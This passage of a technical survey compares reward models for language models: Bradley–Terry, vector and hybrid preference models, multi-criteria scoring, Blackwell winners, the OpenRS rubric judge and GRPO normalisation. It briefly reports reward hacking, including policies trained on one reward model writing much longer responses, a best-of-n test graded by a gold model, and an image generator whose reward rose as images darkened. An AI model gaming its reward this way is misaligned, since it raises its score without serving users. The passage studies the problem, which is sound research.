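Most of the change came from a better Bradley–Terry model. In the chat category, the original 2B version scored 67.3% and the retrained one 81.6%, which is higher than the original vector model's 79.6%. A scaling factor in the loss may explain the improvement. Huang and colleagues used the same factor for every model, while Zhang and colleagues mention it only for their own model.

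The remaining lead can't come from modelling cycles, because RewardBench consists of separate pairs. Choosing the vector length that scored best on RewardBench itself also favours the vector model a little, since there was only one version of the Bradley–Terry model.

### Longer responses after policy training

Zhang and colleagues then used both kinds of model to train a policy, Llama 3 8B, over three rounds. They tried the existing SPPO and their own General Preference Optimization (GPO), both self-play methods in which the policy's own responses compete with one another. They evaluated the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Judges tend to favour long responses, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate.

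The table gives the results after the third round. Each cell shows the result for the policy trained with the Bradley–Terry model, followed by the result for the policy trained with the vector model.

| Preference model | Method | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | SPPO | 42.1, 45.6 | 40.0, 36.1 | 2,136, 2,498 |
| 2B | GPO | 44.2, 48.3 | 42.2, 37.7 | 2,151, 2,582 |
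| 8B | SPPO | 40.9, 41.6 | 42.6, 39.5 | 1,948, 2,385 |
| 8B | GPO | 38.6, 41.5 | 40.4, 39.0 | 1,969, 3,249 |

In all four comparisons, the vector model led to a higher raw win rate but a lower length-controlled win rate. Policies trained with it wrote responses 17% to 65% longer. The pattern was the same when GPT-4o mini was the judge. The length-controlled results had been mixed after the first round, so the disadvantage grew with training.

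Zhang and colleagues suggest that the vectors may better capture the value of comprehensive answers, which the length-controlled measure penalises. The vector model may instead have learned a stronger bias towards length. Results on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades responses out of ten, fit the second explanation slightly better. The vector model's policy scored lower in three of the four third-round comparisons, and the policy with the longest responses did worst, at 7.54 against 8.26 for its Bradley–Terry counterpart.

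A follow-up experiment adjusted GPO for response length and trained for one round. The length-controlled win rates were then almost identical, at 45.55% for the vector model and 45.51% for Bradley–Terry.

### Measuring how much of a preference is cyclic

The vector model mixes rankings and cycles in one formula, but it is possible to separate them, as in Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena votes. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, did this for game-playing programs, using combinatorial Hodge theory, a branch of mathematics that splits flows on a network into simpler parts. The same method works for any table of log odds between n responses. First, give each response a score equal to its average log odds against the whole set, counting zero for itself:

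$$r_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_{ij}$$

The difference r_i − r_j is the transitive part of the log odds for i over j. Whatever remains is the cyclic part:

$$c_{ij}=s_{ij}-(r_i-r_j)$$

A table of log odds can be split in only one way into a part given by scores and a cyclic part. The sums of squares of the two parts add up to the sum of squares of the original log odds, so the cyclic part has a well-defined share of the total. Bradley–Terry fits the table perfectly if and only if that share is zero. According to *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024), the cyclic part for m items has (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 dimensions. Ten responses give 36 cyclic dimensions and nine free scores, which add up to the 45 pairs.

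The health votes are again entirely cyclic, while the earlier answers D, E and F are a mixture:

| Comparison | Win rate | Log odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D over E | 60% | 0.41 | −0.33 | 0.73 |
| E over F | 90% | 2.20 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| F over D | 40% | −0.41 | −1.14 | 0.73 |

The cyclic part is 31% of the total, even though these majorities contain no cycle. The transitive scores put E ahead of D, as the Bradley–Terry fit did.

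Other decompositions avoid this. The one in *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) doesn't require the transitive part to be a difference between scores. (Elo is the chess rating system, which uses the same formula as Bradley–Terry.) According to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023), this approach divides the table into planes like those of the vector model, at most one of which is transitive. Three points within half a turn of one another can reproduce the win rates for D, E and F exactly, so in this decomposition those preferences have no cyclic part.

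The cyclic share also depends on which responses are in the set. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that adding copies of a program raises the rating of any program that beats it. If you add an exact copy of health answer B, answer A has two wins and one loss, so it comes first on the transitive scores. The cyclic share falls from 100% to 90%.

During policy training, GPO rewards each response according to its average log odds against the responses sampled for the same prompt. That average is the transitive score, so the cyclic part cancels out within each sample. If the policy sampled A, B and C once each, all three would get a signal of zero.

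### Adding a score to the vectors

Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed a rating system that gives each program both an ordinary Elo rating and a vector. Its prediction adds the rating difference to the antisymmetric product of the vectors. They tested it on eight Go programs, three of which formed a cycle. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second always beat the program Zen, and Zen beat the first in 60%. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three match-ups, while the extended system predicted all three correctly.

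Eight years later, Huang and colleagues applied the same form to language models as the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model:

$$s_{ij}=(r_i-r_j)+v_i^{\top}Wv_j$$

Here r is a scalar reward, v is a vector, and W is a matrix that makes the second term antisymmetric, as in the General Preference Model. One network produces both r and v, so the amount of computation still grows only linearly with the number of responses.

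Their reason for adding the score is that a cycle can leave no room for a clear winner. Suppose a fourth health answer, G, is better than A, B and C in every respect. In the plane, G can beat all three only if they all lie within the half-turn anticlockwise from G. But A, B and C are 120° apart, so no half-turn contains more than two of them. The algebra gives the same result. The vectors of A, B and C add up to zero, and the formula is linear in each vector, so

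$$s_{GA}+s_{GB}+s_{GC}=0$$

wherever G is. If G beats one of the answers, it must lose to another.

Adding a scalar reward solves the problem. If G has a reward of 3, the others have a reward of 0, and G's vector is as long as theirs, the vector term changes G's log odds against each answer by at most 0.80. Those log odds are at least 2.2, so G wins at least 90% of the time. The cycle among the other three is unchanged.

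Longer vectors can solve it too. With four numbers per response, A, B and C can form their cycle in one plane and share a single point in the other, where G beats them all. Huang and colleagues argue that any fixed length fails for some cycle. For example, suppose five responses are arranged in a circle and each beats the next two with odds of two to one. Reproducing those odds requires all four dimensions, and the five vectors again add up to zero.

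They tested this on artificial data with three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beat them all. Accuracy first rose from 50% to about 75%, the level a model reaches by identifying the winner and guessing on the cycle, and then towards 100% as models learned the cycle. The hybrid model identified the winner sooner than a vector model with four numbers and ended with higher accuracy. A vector model with two numbers failed to learn the cycle.

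### Small gains on RewardBench 2

Evidence from ordinary preferences is much weaker. Huang and colleagues used *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which was designed to be harder than the original RewardBench. In most of its categories, a model has to pick the one good response out of four. With an eight-billion-parameter base model, Bradley–Terry averaged 70.10%, the best vector model 70.08% and the best hybrid 70.95%. The table converts these percentages into numbers of correct items.

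| Category | Items | Bradley–Terry | Vector model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 307 | 316 | 325 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | 55 | 54 | 56 |
| Maths | 183 | 118 | 114 | 110 |
| Safety | 450 | 417 | 415 | 418 |
| Focus | 495 | 450 | 466 | 469 |
| Ties | 102 | 75 | 73 | 76 |

Huang and colleagues emphasize the results on Ties, where each question has several right answers. One example is a question that asks for a colour of the rainbow. They say the hybrid's result there confirms that it can handle equally good responses. But its improvement over Bradley–Terry, from 73.53% to 74.51%, is one item out of 102. A vector model with four numbers also scored 73.53%.

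The Ties scores that Huang and colleagues report may not measure that ability. The official score, as Malik and colleagues define it, also depends on whether the gaps between right answers are smaller than the gap between right and wrong ones. Huang and colleagues' scores all correspond to whole numbers of items, which suggests that they used plain accuracy.

Most of the overall gain comes from factuality and focus, where the vector model also beat Bradley–Terry. The hybrid lost eight items in maths. Minor design changes had effects of a similar size. Removing the requirement that vectors have length 1 improved a larger version of the hybrid from 70.67% to 71.25%, which is better than the headline result.

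Data made a much bigger difference. Malik and colleagues report 84.1% for the eight-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, the scalar model whose developers focused on collecting better preference pairs.

### How much the cyclic part contributes

The hybrid's two terms don't always separate rankings from cycles, because the vector term is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero. In one trained model, Huang and colleagues found an average of about (0.13, −0.51), which is far from zero for vectors of length 1. They acknowledge that the vectors may be capturing some of the ranking. To measure how cyclic the model's preferences are, a developer would have to compute its full table of log odds for a set of responses and split the table into a ranking part and a cyclic part.

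The hybrid produced better policies in some experiments. Huang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama policy for three rounds with SPPO, using preference models of two sizes. They also tried changing the weights of the two terms between rounds. The table gives third-round win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length, and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts.

| Preference model | AlpacaEval, 2B | AlpacaEval, 8B | Arena-Hard, 2B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
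|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 40.1 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 43.7 |
| Vector model | 40.3 | 41.1 | 42.1 | 41.2 |
| Hybrid, fixed weights | 43.0 | 40.6 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Hybrid, changing weights | 44.8 | 41.9 | 46.8 | 44.7 |

With the 2B preference model, the hybrid with changing weights beat Bradley–Terry by 4.7 points on AlpacaEval and 5.9 on Arena-Hard. With the 8B model, it led by only 1.3 and 1.0 points. In another test, which used the 2B preference models and a stronger policy, Gemma 2 9B, the hybrid won 52.2% on AlpacaEval against 48.8% for Bradley–Terry.

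However, the changing weights mostly suppress the cyclic part. In round t, the method multiplies the scalar term by 1 + 1/√t and the vector term by 1 − 1/√t. This gives weights of 2 and 0 in the first round, 1.71 and 0.29 in the second, and 1.58 and 0.42 in the third. The policy therefore trains on an ordinary scalar reward in the first round, and the vector term stays below half its normal weight in all three.

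Huang and colleagues also tried the reverse, starting with the vector term alone. With the 8B preference model, this gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 38.7%, compared with 40.6% for fixed weights and 41.9% for the original schedule. They interpret this as a reason to teach general quality before finer distinctions. A simpler explanation is that most of the useful signal comes from the scalar term, and three rounds of training aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

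## Comparing responses criterion by criterion

The General Preference Model can represent the cycle among the three health answers, but none of the numbers in its vectors stands for accuracy, warmth or brevity. A developer who wants to find out why one answer beat another, or to make warmth count for more, needs a model that keeps the criteria separate. For each criterion, such a model can either score each response on its own or compare two responses. Either way, the developer still has to decide how to combine the results.

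### One score per criterion

The simplest design gives a reward model a separate output for each criterion instead of a single output. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model, trained on HelpSteer2, a public NVIDIA dataset in which annotators rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The last layer outputs five numbers, and training minimises the squared difference between these and the annotators' ratings. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, the numbers can be interpreted on their own. A helpfulness score of 4 means perfectly helpful and 0 means not helpful, so a developer can set a minimum and discard every response below it.

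Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, extended this design to 19 criteria in a model called ArmoRM. If r_k(x, y) is the score of response y on criterion k, the overall reward is

$$R(x,y)=\sum_k g_k(x)\,\big(r_k(x,y)-\lambda_k\,r_{\text{verbosity}}(x,y)\big)$$

The weights g_k(x) are never negative and add up to 1. A small network, the gate, computes them from the prompt alone. Fixed weights would be too rigid, because safety should count for a lot when a prompt could lead to a harmful answer and for little when it is about algebra. For a question about drug doses, the gate might give more weight to accuracy, which ranked health answer A first in the earlier example. For a message from someone frightened by a diagnosis, it might give more weight to warmth, which ranked B first.

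The λ_k term corrects for verbosity. Most of the criterion scores are strongly correlated with verbosity, and non-negative weights can't cancel this correlation. The researchers therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores, just large enough to remove the correlation on a reference dataset.

In training, the model first learns the criterion scores from ratings. The researchers then freeze those scores and fit the gate to ordinary preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, so the weights come from people's overall choices.

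ArmoRM uses the scalar model of Dong and colleagues as its base and leaves that network unchanged. The table compares the two on RewardBench.

| Category | Scalar | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Hard chat | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |

Since the base network stayed the same, its final vector must already have held information that the single score didn't capture. This fits the probing experiments on MRMBench. But ArmoRM also learned from a lot of extra data, including ten preference datasets for the gate. The comparison also doesn't include a version with fixed weights, so we can't tell how much the gate contributed.

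For any one prompt, ArmoRM's weights are fixed, so it is a scalar reward model whose score is broken down by criterion. It therefore still can't represent cyclic preferences.

### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

Ratings and preferences usually come from different datasets, so it is hard to tell which is better for training. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected both for the same pairs of responses. Annotators rated each response, then marked which they preferred and how strongly on a six-point scale with no option for a tie.

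The two kinds of label mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to record some differences that people notice when they compare responses directly.

The researchers trained 70-billion-parameter models on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench.

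| Training data | Average |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five criteria | 92.4 |
| Ratings for helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 |
| Preferences, with strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences with strength | 93.7 |

Each pair's Bradley–Terry loss was multiplied by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference. With this scaling, models trained on preferences did about as well as models trained on ratings, and training on one and then the other did best. A further adjustment to the combined model's weights raised its score to 94.1. Models that read both responses and picked one reached at most 90.0, though they were trained on fewer than 7,000 examples.

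Keeping all five criteria made the model slightly less accurate than using helpfulness alone. RewardBench does not measure whether a model can identify a response as correct but rambling. The experiment may also understate the difference between ratings and preferences, because the annotators stated their preferences just after rating both responses.

Before training on preferences, the researchers removed pairs on which annotators disagreed widely and the 22% of pairs where the average preference rounded to zero. This raised a measure of agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Filtering this way is a sensible way to remove careless labels, but it also removes pairs on which careful annotators disagree because they weigh the criteria differently.

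### Learning from both at once

Detailed ratings are harder to collect than choices, so models with one score per criterion often have too little data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) address this in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* by training one network to output both an overall score and a score for each criterion. The loss is the sum of the Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs and the squared error on ratings. The two datasets don't have to contain the same responses.

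Both outputs did better than when each was trained alone. With a two-billion-parameter model and 40,000 preference pairs, the overall score's RewardBench average rose from 64.2 to 71.0. When responses were ranked by the average of their criterion scores, the result rose from 55.8 to 65.4, and from 66.0 to 79.9 with a seven-billion-parameter model. Some improvement is unsurprising, because each model trained alone saw only one of the two datasets.

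The paper also reports that its 7B model beat a 70B model trained on the same ratings, 89.0 to 88.8. The smaller model was also trained on the preference pairs.

A more interesting result concerns reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without getting better. The researchers used each reward model to pick the best of up to 405 responses, then had a separate "gold" reward model grade the ones it picked. In one test, with a 2B scalar model, the gold score fell as the number of responses grew. With the jointly trained model it kept rising, even when only the overall score did the picking. So learning about criteria can make a single score more robust even if the criterion scores are thrown away afterwards. (The gold model was itself a preference model trained on a broader version of the data, so this isn't quite the same as people liking the responses more.)

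Zhang, Liu and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this. Under certain assumptions, including that the ratings and preferences broadly agree, a response's average criterion score is at least

$$c\,r(x,y)-\varepsilon$$

where r is the overall score, c is not negative and ε is a constant. The theorem also assumes that the network's features are bounded, and in that case a large enough ε always makes the statement true. The guarantee is therefore only useful if ε is small. It also covers only the average, so a response could have a high overall score and still do badly on one criterion.

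### A compromise that no weights will choose

Even with perfect criterion scores, a weighted sum can never select some reasonable responses. Suppose three new health answers have these scores out of ten:

| Answer | Accuracy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| H | 9 | 1 |
| J | 4 | 4 |
| K | 1 | 9 |

If accuracy has weight w and warmth has weight 1 − w, H scores 1 + 8w, J scores 4 and K scores 9 − 8w. H scores at least 5 when w is a half or more, and K scores at least 5 when w is a half or less, so J never comes first. But neither H nor K beats J on both criteria, and J is the only choice for someone who wants at least 3 on each.

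On a graph with accuracy on one axis and warmth on the other, J lies below the straight line from H to K. The available trade-offs are not convex, so a line between two of them can pass through points that no answer reaches. A weighted sum can rank an answer first only if it lies on the outer edge of the set, so it can never rank J first. ArmoRM's gate would have the same problem, since it only changes the weights w from prompt to prompt.

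This is a limit of weighted sums, and other kinds of single score can avoid it. Scoring each answer by the lower of its two criterion scores gives J a 4 and the others a 1. Multiplying the two scores also ranks J first, with 16 for J and 9 for the others.

A policy can also mix its answers, giving H half the time and K the other half. This averages 5 on both criteria, which looks better than J, but every user gets an answer that is either cold or mostly wrong. The weighted sum can't single out this mix either, because H, K and every mix of them tie at 5 with equal weights, and either H or K scores highest with any other weights.

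### The Blackwell winner

Instead of scoring responses, Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, keep a separate table of pairwise results for each criterion. They call the stack of tables a preference tensor. Each entry is the probability that people prefer option i to option j on one criterion. For the original health answers, whose rankings on each criterion are clear, the entries are all 0 or 1:

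| Comparison | Accuracy | Warmth | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B over C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C over A | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A joint model would keep only the average of each row.

The next step is to define a target set, S, of all acceptable combinations of win rates. S might require a win rate of at least 40% on each criterion, or at least 30% on each with the win rates adding up to at least 90%. If a combination is acceptable, raising any of its win rates must leave it acceptable.

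No option may meet the target against every rival, so the method looks for the probability distribution over options that comes closest in the worst case:

$$\pi^*\in\arg\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\pi'}\,\rho\big(P(\pi,\pi'),S\big)$$

Here P(π, π′) is the list of win rates of π against a rival π′, one for each criterion, and ρ is the distance from that list to the target set. Bhatia and colleagues call π* the Blackwell winner, after David Blackwell's 1950s work on games with several payoffs. With one criterion and a target of at least 50%, π* becomes the von Neumann winner, a distribution that no other option or distribution beats more than half the time. For the health votes, this distribution gives each answer a probability of one third.

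They prove that a weighted sum need not find the Blackwell winner, using just two options. Think of one car that is always more comfortable and another that is always faster. The target is to win at least half the time on both comfort and speed. A policy that picks the comfortable car with probability p has these win rates:

| Rival | Comfort | Speed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable car | p/2 | 1 − p/2 | (1 − p)/2 |
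| Fast car | 1/2 + p/2 | 1/2 − p/2 | p/2 |

The larger of the two shortfalls is smallest when p is a half, so the Blackwell winner is an even mix, which misses the target by 25 percentage points. If we instead combine the criteria with weights, the comfortable car wins when comfort has more weight, and the fast car wins when speed has more. With equal weights, both cars and every mix of them tie, so no choice of weights makes the even mix the only winner.

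Target sets can express everything that weights can, because for any set of weights, some target set makes the weighted winner a Blackwell winner.

If the target set is convex, finding the winner is a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods can solve. The number of comparisons needed grows with the number of criteria and with the square of the number of options. That's manageable for five driving policies but not for all the responses a language model could write, unless a model fills in the missing comparisons.

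### Mixed driving policies

Bhatia and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated self-driving car. They programmed five driving policies and asked 50 people to compare every pair on five criteria: which was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative, and less likely to crash. The participants also said which car they would rather ride in.

A cautious policy beat each of the others on this overall question. It also won under all nine sets of weights the researchers tried, including the average of the participants' weights. Before collecting the data, the researchers had fixed two target sets that favoured safe driving, and each produced a mixed policy. Under a mixed policy, the car picked one of the five policies at random every 18 time steps, so a single trip could combine several styles.

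Another 41 people then compared the mixed policies with the original five. They preferred one mix to the cautious policy 66% of the time (p = 0.0298), but preferred the cautious policy to the other mix 71% of the time. The researchers had predicted that at least one mix would win, which gave them two chances to be right. A standard correction for this doubles the p-value to about 0.06.

The successful mix used the cautious policy 31% of the time and a more opportunistic one 65% of the time. Under the tensor's assumption that a mix's win rate on each criterion is the average of its parts' win rates, the first group's comparisons give the expected results below, all against the cautious policy.

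| Question | Expected for the mix | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Less aggressive | 45% | 66% |
| More predictable | 44% | 61% |
| Quicker | 43% | 44% |
| More conservative | 44% | 71% |
| Lower collision risk | 45% | 59% |
| Overall | 42% | 66% |

The overall result supports the argument that people can like a mix more than its parts, but the mix didn't win for the reason the theory gives. It also did much better than expected on four of the five criteria, where simple averaging should work according to the theory. Different people took part in the two stages, which might explain some of this. Switching styles during a trip may also create a new way of driving, which people judge as a whole.

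The result may not carry over to chatbots. A passenger experiences both driving styles in one trip, but someone who asks a health question gets either H or K.

### Criteria written for each pair

All of these methods use a fixed list of criteria. The Open Rubric System, or OpenRS, which Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, developed at Alibaba, has an LLM judge write new criteria for every pair of responses. The judge works from general guidelines, called a meta-rubric, and needs no special training. It goes through these steps:

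1. It identifies what the user wants and which mistakes would be unacceptable.
2. It lists up to five decisive differences between the two responses.
3. It turns these into criteria and gives each one a weight.
4. It compares the responses on each criterion, with a verdict from −2 (the first is much worse) to 2 (the first is much better).

Ordinary code outside the judge then averages the verdicts:

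$$s_{ij}=\frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where v_k is the verdict on criterion k and w_k is its weight. The system repeats the process with the responses swapped, and records "Same" if the two results conflict.

If only one response breaks a basic rule on safety, facts or instructions, the prompt requires a verdict of 100 or −100 instead of an ordinary average. This works like a minimum standard, so good points elsewhere can't make up for a dangerous mistake.

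With a 235-billion-parameter judge, OpenRS scored 90.7 on RewardBench 2. A pointwise version using the same judge and meta-rubric scored 86.1. Jia and colleagues also removed other parts of the system:

| Version | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 90.7 |
| No explicit list of differences | 88.9 |
| Criteria written from the question alone | 86.2 |
| Pointwise scoring | 86.1 |
| Original meta-rubric, before refinement | 85.4 |

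Writing the criteria before seeing the responses hurt performance almost as much as giving up pairwise judging, so a good part of the advantage seems to come from choosing criteria that fit the pair. Refining the meta-rubric mattered even more. An automated search edited it repeatedly and kept the versions that agreed best with about 2,000 human-labelled pairs. OpenRS therefore still learns from preference data, but it stores what it learns as readable text.

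The best scalar model in the comparison, an eight-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 84.1, but OpenRS's judge is about thirty times larger. A fairer test uses the same 8B base model, Qwen3-8B, for both:

| Benchmark | Scalar | OpenRS |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 78.2 | 75.1 |
| Chinese votes from Chatbot Arena | 76.4 | 73.5 |
| RM-Bench | 82.6 | 92.4 |
| JudgeBench | 73.4 | 89.5 |

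OpenRS has the higher average, 82.6 to 77.6, but each system wins on two benchmarks. The scalar model better predicts ordinary users' votes. OpenRS is far ahead on JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. The judge may benefit there simply from writing out its analysis, as the reasoning judges described earlier did.

### What changed in policy training

Jia and colleagues then trained the same policy with three different rewards. For the pairwise reward, OpenRS compared each response with one anchor response from the same group and gave the policy a single number.

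| Benchmark | Scalar | Pointwise OpenRS | Pairwise OpenRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

More than 70% of the gain over the scalar reward comes from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model grades creative writing. Without it, the gain in the average score shrinks from 2.9 points to 1.0. The score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, fell by a point, even though the researchers describe the new policy's writing as emotionally richer.

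The comparison with the scalar reward also changes several things at once. OpenRS used a 235B judge, and its reward included points for passing programmatic checks, such as word limits. The pointwise version is a better baseline because it follows the same principles, and pairwise judging beat it by 1.9 points. This is some evidence for comparing responses criterion by criterion, but it comes from a single policy model.

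The judge also had trouble telling the policy's responses apart. The share of "Same" results rose from about 30% at the start of training to 45%, compared with 6% to 20% on the four public benchmarks. This is expected because responses from one policy tend to be alike, but almost half the comparisons gave no clear preference. Scoring took 45% of the training time, with the judge running on 128 GPUs.

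### Cycles and the choice of weights

Giving a separate verdict on each criterion doesn't get rid of cycles. If a judge gives equally weighted verdicts of 1 or −1 on the original health answers, averaging them is equivalent to counting the criteria each answer wins. The cycle returns, with A over B, B over C and C over A each averaging a third. Changing the weights leaves the cycle in place as long as every criterion has less than half the total weight. If one criterion has more than half, the result is that criterion's own ranking.

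The result also depends on the size of the verdicts. If they equal the gaps between the scores, A's verdicts against B are 1, −2 and 1, which average to zero, and all three answers tie. With fixed weights, averaging such verdicts gives the difference between the two answers' weighted sums of scores, so the pairwise method is equivalent to a scalar reward model but takes more computation. It can differ from a scalar model only if the verdicts don't equal the gaps, or if the criteria and weights change from pair to pair, as they do in OpenRS.

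Even with accurate judgements on each criterion, someone also has to choose the weights. ArmoRM learns its weights from preference pairs, so they reflect the priorities of whoever labelled the pairs. In the driving study, participants' average weights were nearly equal, between 0.18 and 0.22 for every criterion, but individual participants could still have disagreed strongly. Target sets also have to be chosen. The researchers chose both of theirs to favour safety, but most people liked the policy produced with one and rejected the policy produced with the other.

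OpenRS at least makes some of these choices explicit. Under its general guidelines, the judge should value gentle wording, emotional support, vivid metaphors and moments of surprise, along with accuracy and efficiency. A hospital could delete the line about surprise without retraining the judge, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give warmth in a message about a diagnosis.

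## Group-wise judgements within a set of responses

OpenRS compares responses two at a time, whereas group-wise methods consider a whole set together. Researchers use "group-wise" for three practices: choosing from a set, scoring a set in one reading, and rescaling scores that a model gave to each response separately.

### Choosing, joint scoring and normalising

When an annotator chooses the best response y from a set Y, the usual model gives each response a score r and predicts

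$$\Pr(y\mid Y)=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'\in Y}e^{r(y')}}$$

With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model. An annotator may instead divide the set into good responses, Y⁺, and bad ones, Y⁻. Set-contrast losses handle this by adding up the terms for the good responses:

$$\Pr(Y^{+}\succ Y^{-})=\frac{\sum_{y\in Y^{+}}e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y\in Y^{+}\cup Y^{-}}e^{r(y)}}$$

In both formulas the score of a response doesn't depend on the rest of the set.

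Joint scoring changes the function itself. A model reads the prompt and all n responses as one text and returns n scores:

$$(s_1,\dots,s_n)=f(x,y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

Health answer A may now get a different score when C is in the set.

Normalising is part of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training policies. GRPO samples a group of G responses to one prompt, gets a reward r_i for each, and computes

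$$A_i=\frac{r_i-m}{d}$$

Here m is the average of the group's rewards, d is their standard deviation, and A_i is the response's advantage. Training makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. The term "group" refers only to how the advantages are calculated, and the rewards can come from a scalar model that scores each response separately.

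### How GRPO magnifies small gaps

Suppose a reward model scores three responses at 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72. The table compares the resulting advantages with those from two other sets of scores.

| Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 | 0.008 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 | 0.327 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Normalising preserves the order of the scores and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, so it adds no information about preferences. It also removes information about how large those gaps are compared with the gaps for other prompts. GRPO therefore trains as strongly on a difference between 0.70 and 0.72 as on one between 0.10 and 0.90, even if the smaller difference is only noise.

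Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an illusory advantage. When they trained an image generator with GRPO, the reward model's scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. They propose replacing each score with the image's win rate against the rest of its group. But three images in a strict order have win rates of 0, 0.5 and 1. Normalising these gives −1.22, 0 and 1.22 again, so win rates don't shrink a trivial gap. They can help if direct comparison gets the order right more often, or if one extreme score would otherwise dominate the group.

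Another option, used in Dr. GRPO, is not to divide by the standard deviation. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), this division distinguishes GRPO from its close variants. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested leaving it out with a Bradley–Terry reward model, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 48.7% to 52.6%. The paper's explanation is that each score is a true value plus noise, and dividing amplifies the noise most on prompts where the true values hardly differ. The division made little difference on maths problems scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, where there is no such noise.

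*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains a model to recommend items and rewards it by the share of people who named them. In the extreme case where one list in a group contains an item that one person out of 40 named, and the other lists contain nothing anyone named, the first list gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. One training run diverged under this scheme. The paper describes this as a worst case, though, because another model trained normally once response length was controlled.

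### Luce's choice axiom

The formula for choosing from a set has a property that R. Duncan Luce proposed as an axiom in 1959. Adding an option must leave the relative odds of the other options unchanged. For any two sets Y and Y′ that both contain a and b,

$$\frac{\Pr(a\mid Y)}{\Pr(b\mid Y)}=\frac{\Pr(a\mid Y')}{\Pr(b\mid Y')}$$

The formula satisfies the axiom because the two denominators on each side cancel, leaving exp(r(a) − r(b)). Economists often call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives.

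People's choices break the axiom when a set contains near-copies. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2023) gives an example in which 60% of people want an informative answer and 40% want a concise one, so they split 60% to 40% when offered one of each. If the set instead has two nearly identical informative answers and one concise one, the shares become 30%, 30% and 40%. The best-fitting scores then put the concise answer first, even though 60% of people prefer either informative answer to it.

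Xu and colleagues showed that this can happen with real model responses. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5's answers were usually more concise and GPT-4's more informative. GPT-4 also acted as the annotator, instructed to look for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30%. A reward model trained on pairs chose the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. Another, trained on choices among one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, scored below 50%. The annotator still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but those choices were split among three answers, so each won only about 23%, while the GPT-3.5 answer won 30%.

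Splitting the choices into pairs doesn't solve the problem. In 100 choices among one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, the GPT-3.5 answer wins 30 times and beats three GPT-4 answers each time, which makes 90 pairwise wins. GPT-4 answers win the other 70 choices, but this makes only 70 pairwise wins over GPT-3.5, because each choice contains only one GPT-3.5 answer. Full rankings would avoid this, because an annotator who wanted information would rank all three GPT-4 answers above the GPT-3.5 one.

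The problem can get worse as a policy improves, because a better policy writes more responses of the popular kind, and those responses compete with one another. Xu and colleagues derive the condition for a simplified case with two kinds of response. If 80% of responses are of the popular kind and annotators choose from sets of four, the unpopular kind gets the higher fitted score whenever fewer than about 66% of people prefer the popular one. With pairs, the threshold is the correct 50%.

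### Contrasting good sets with bad ones

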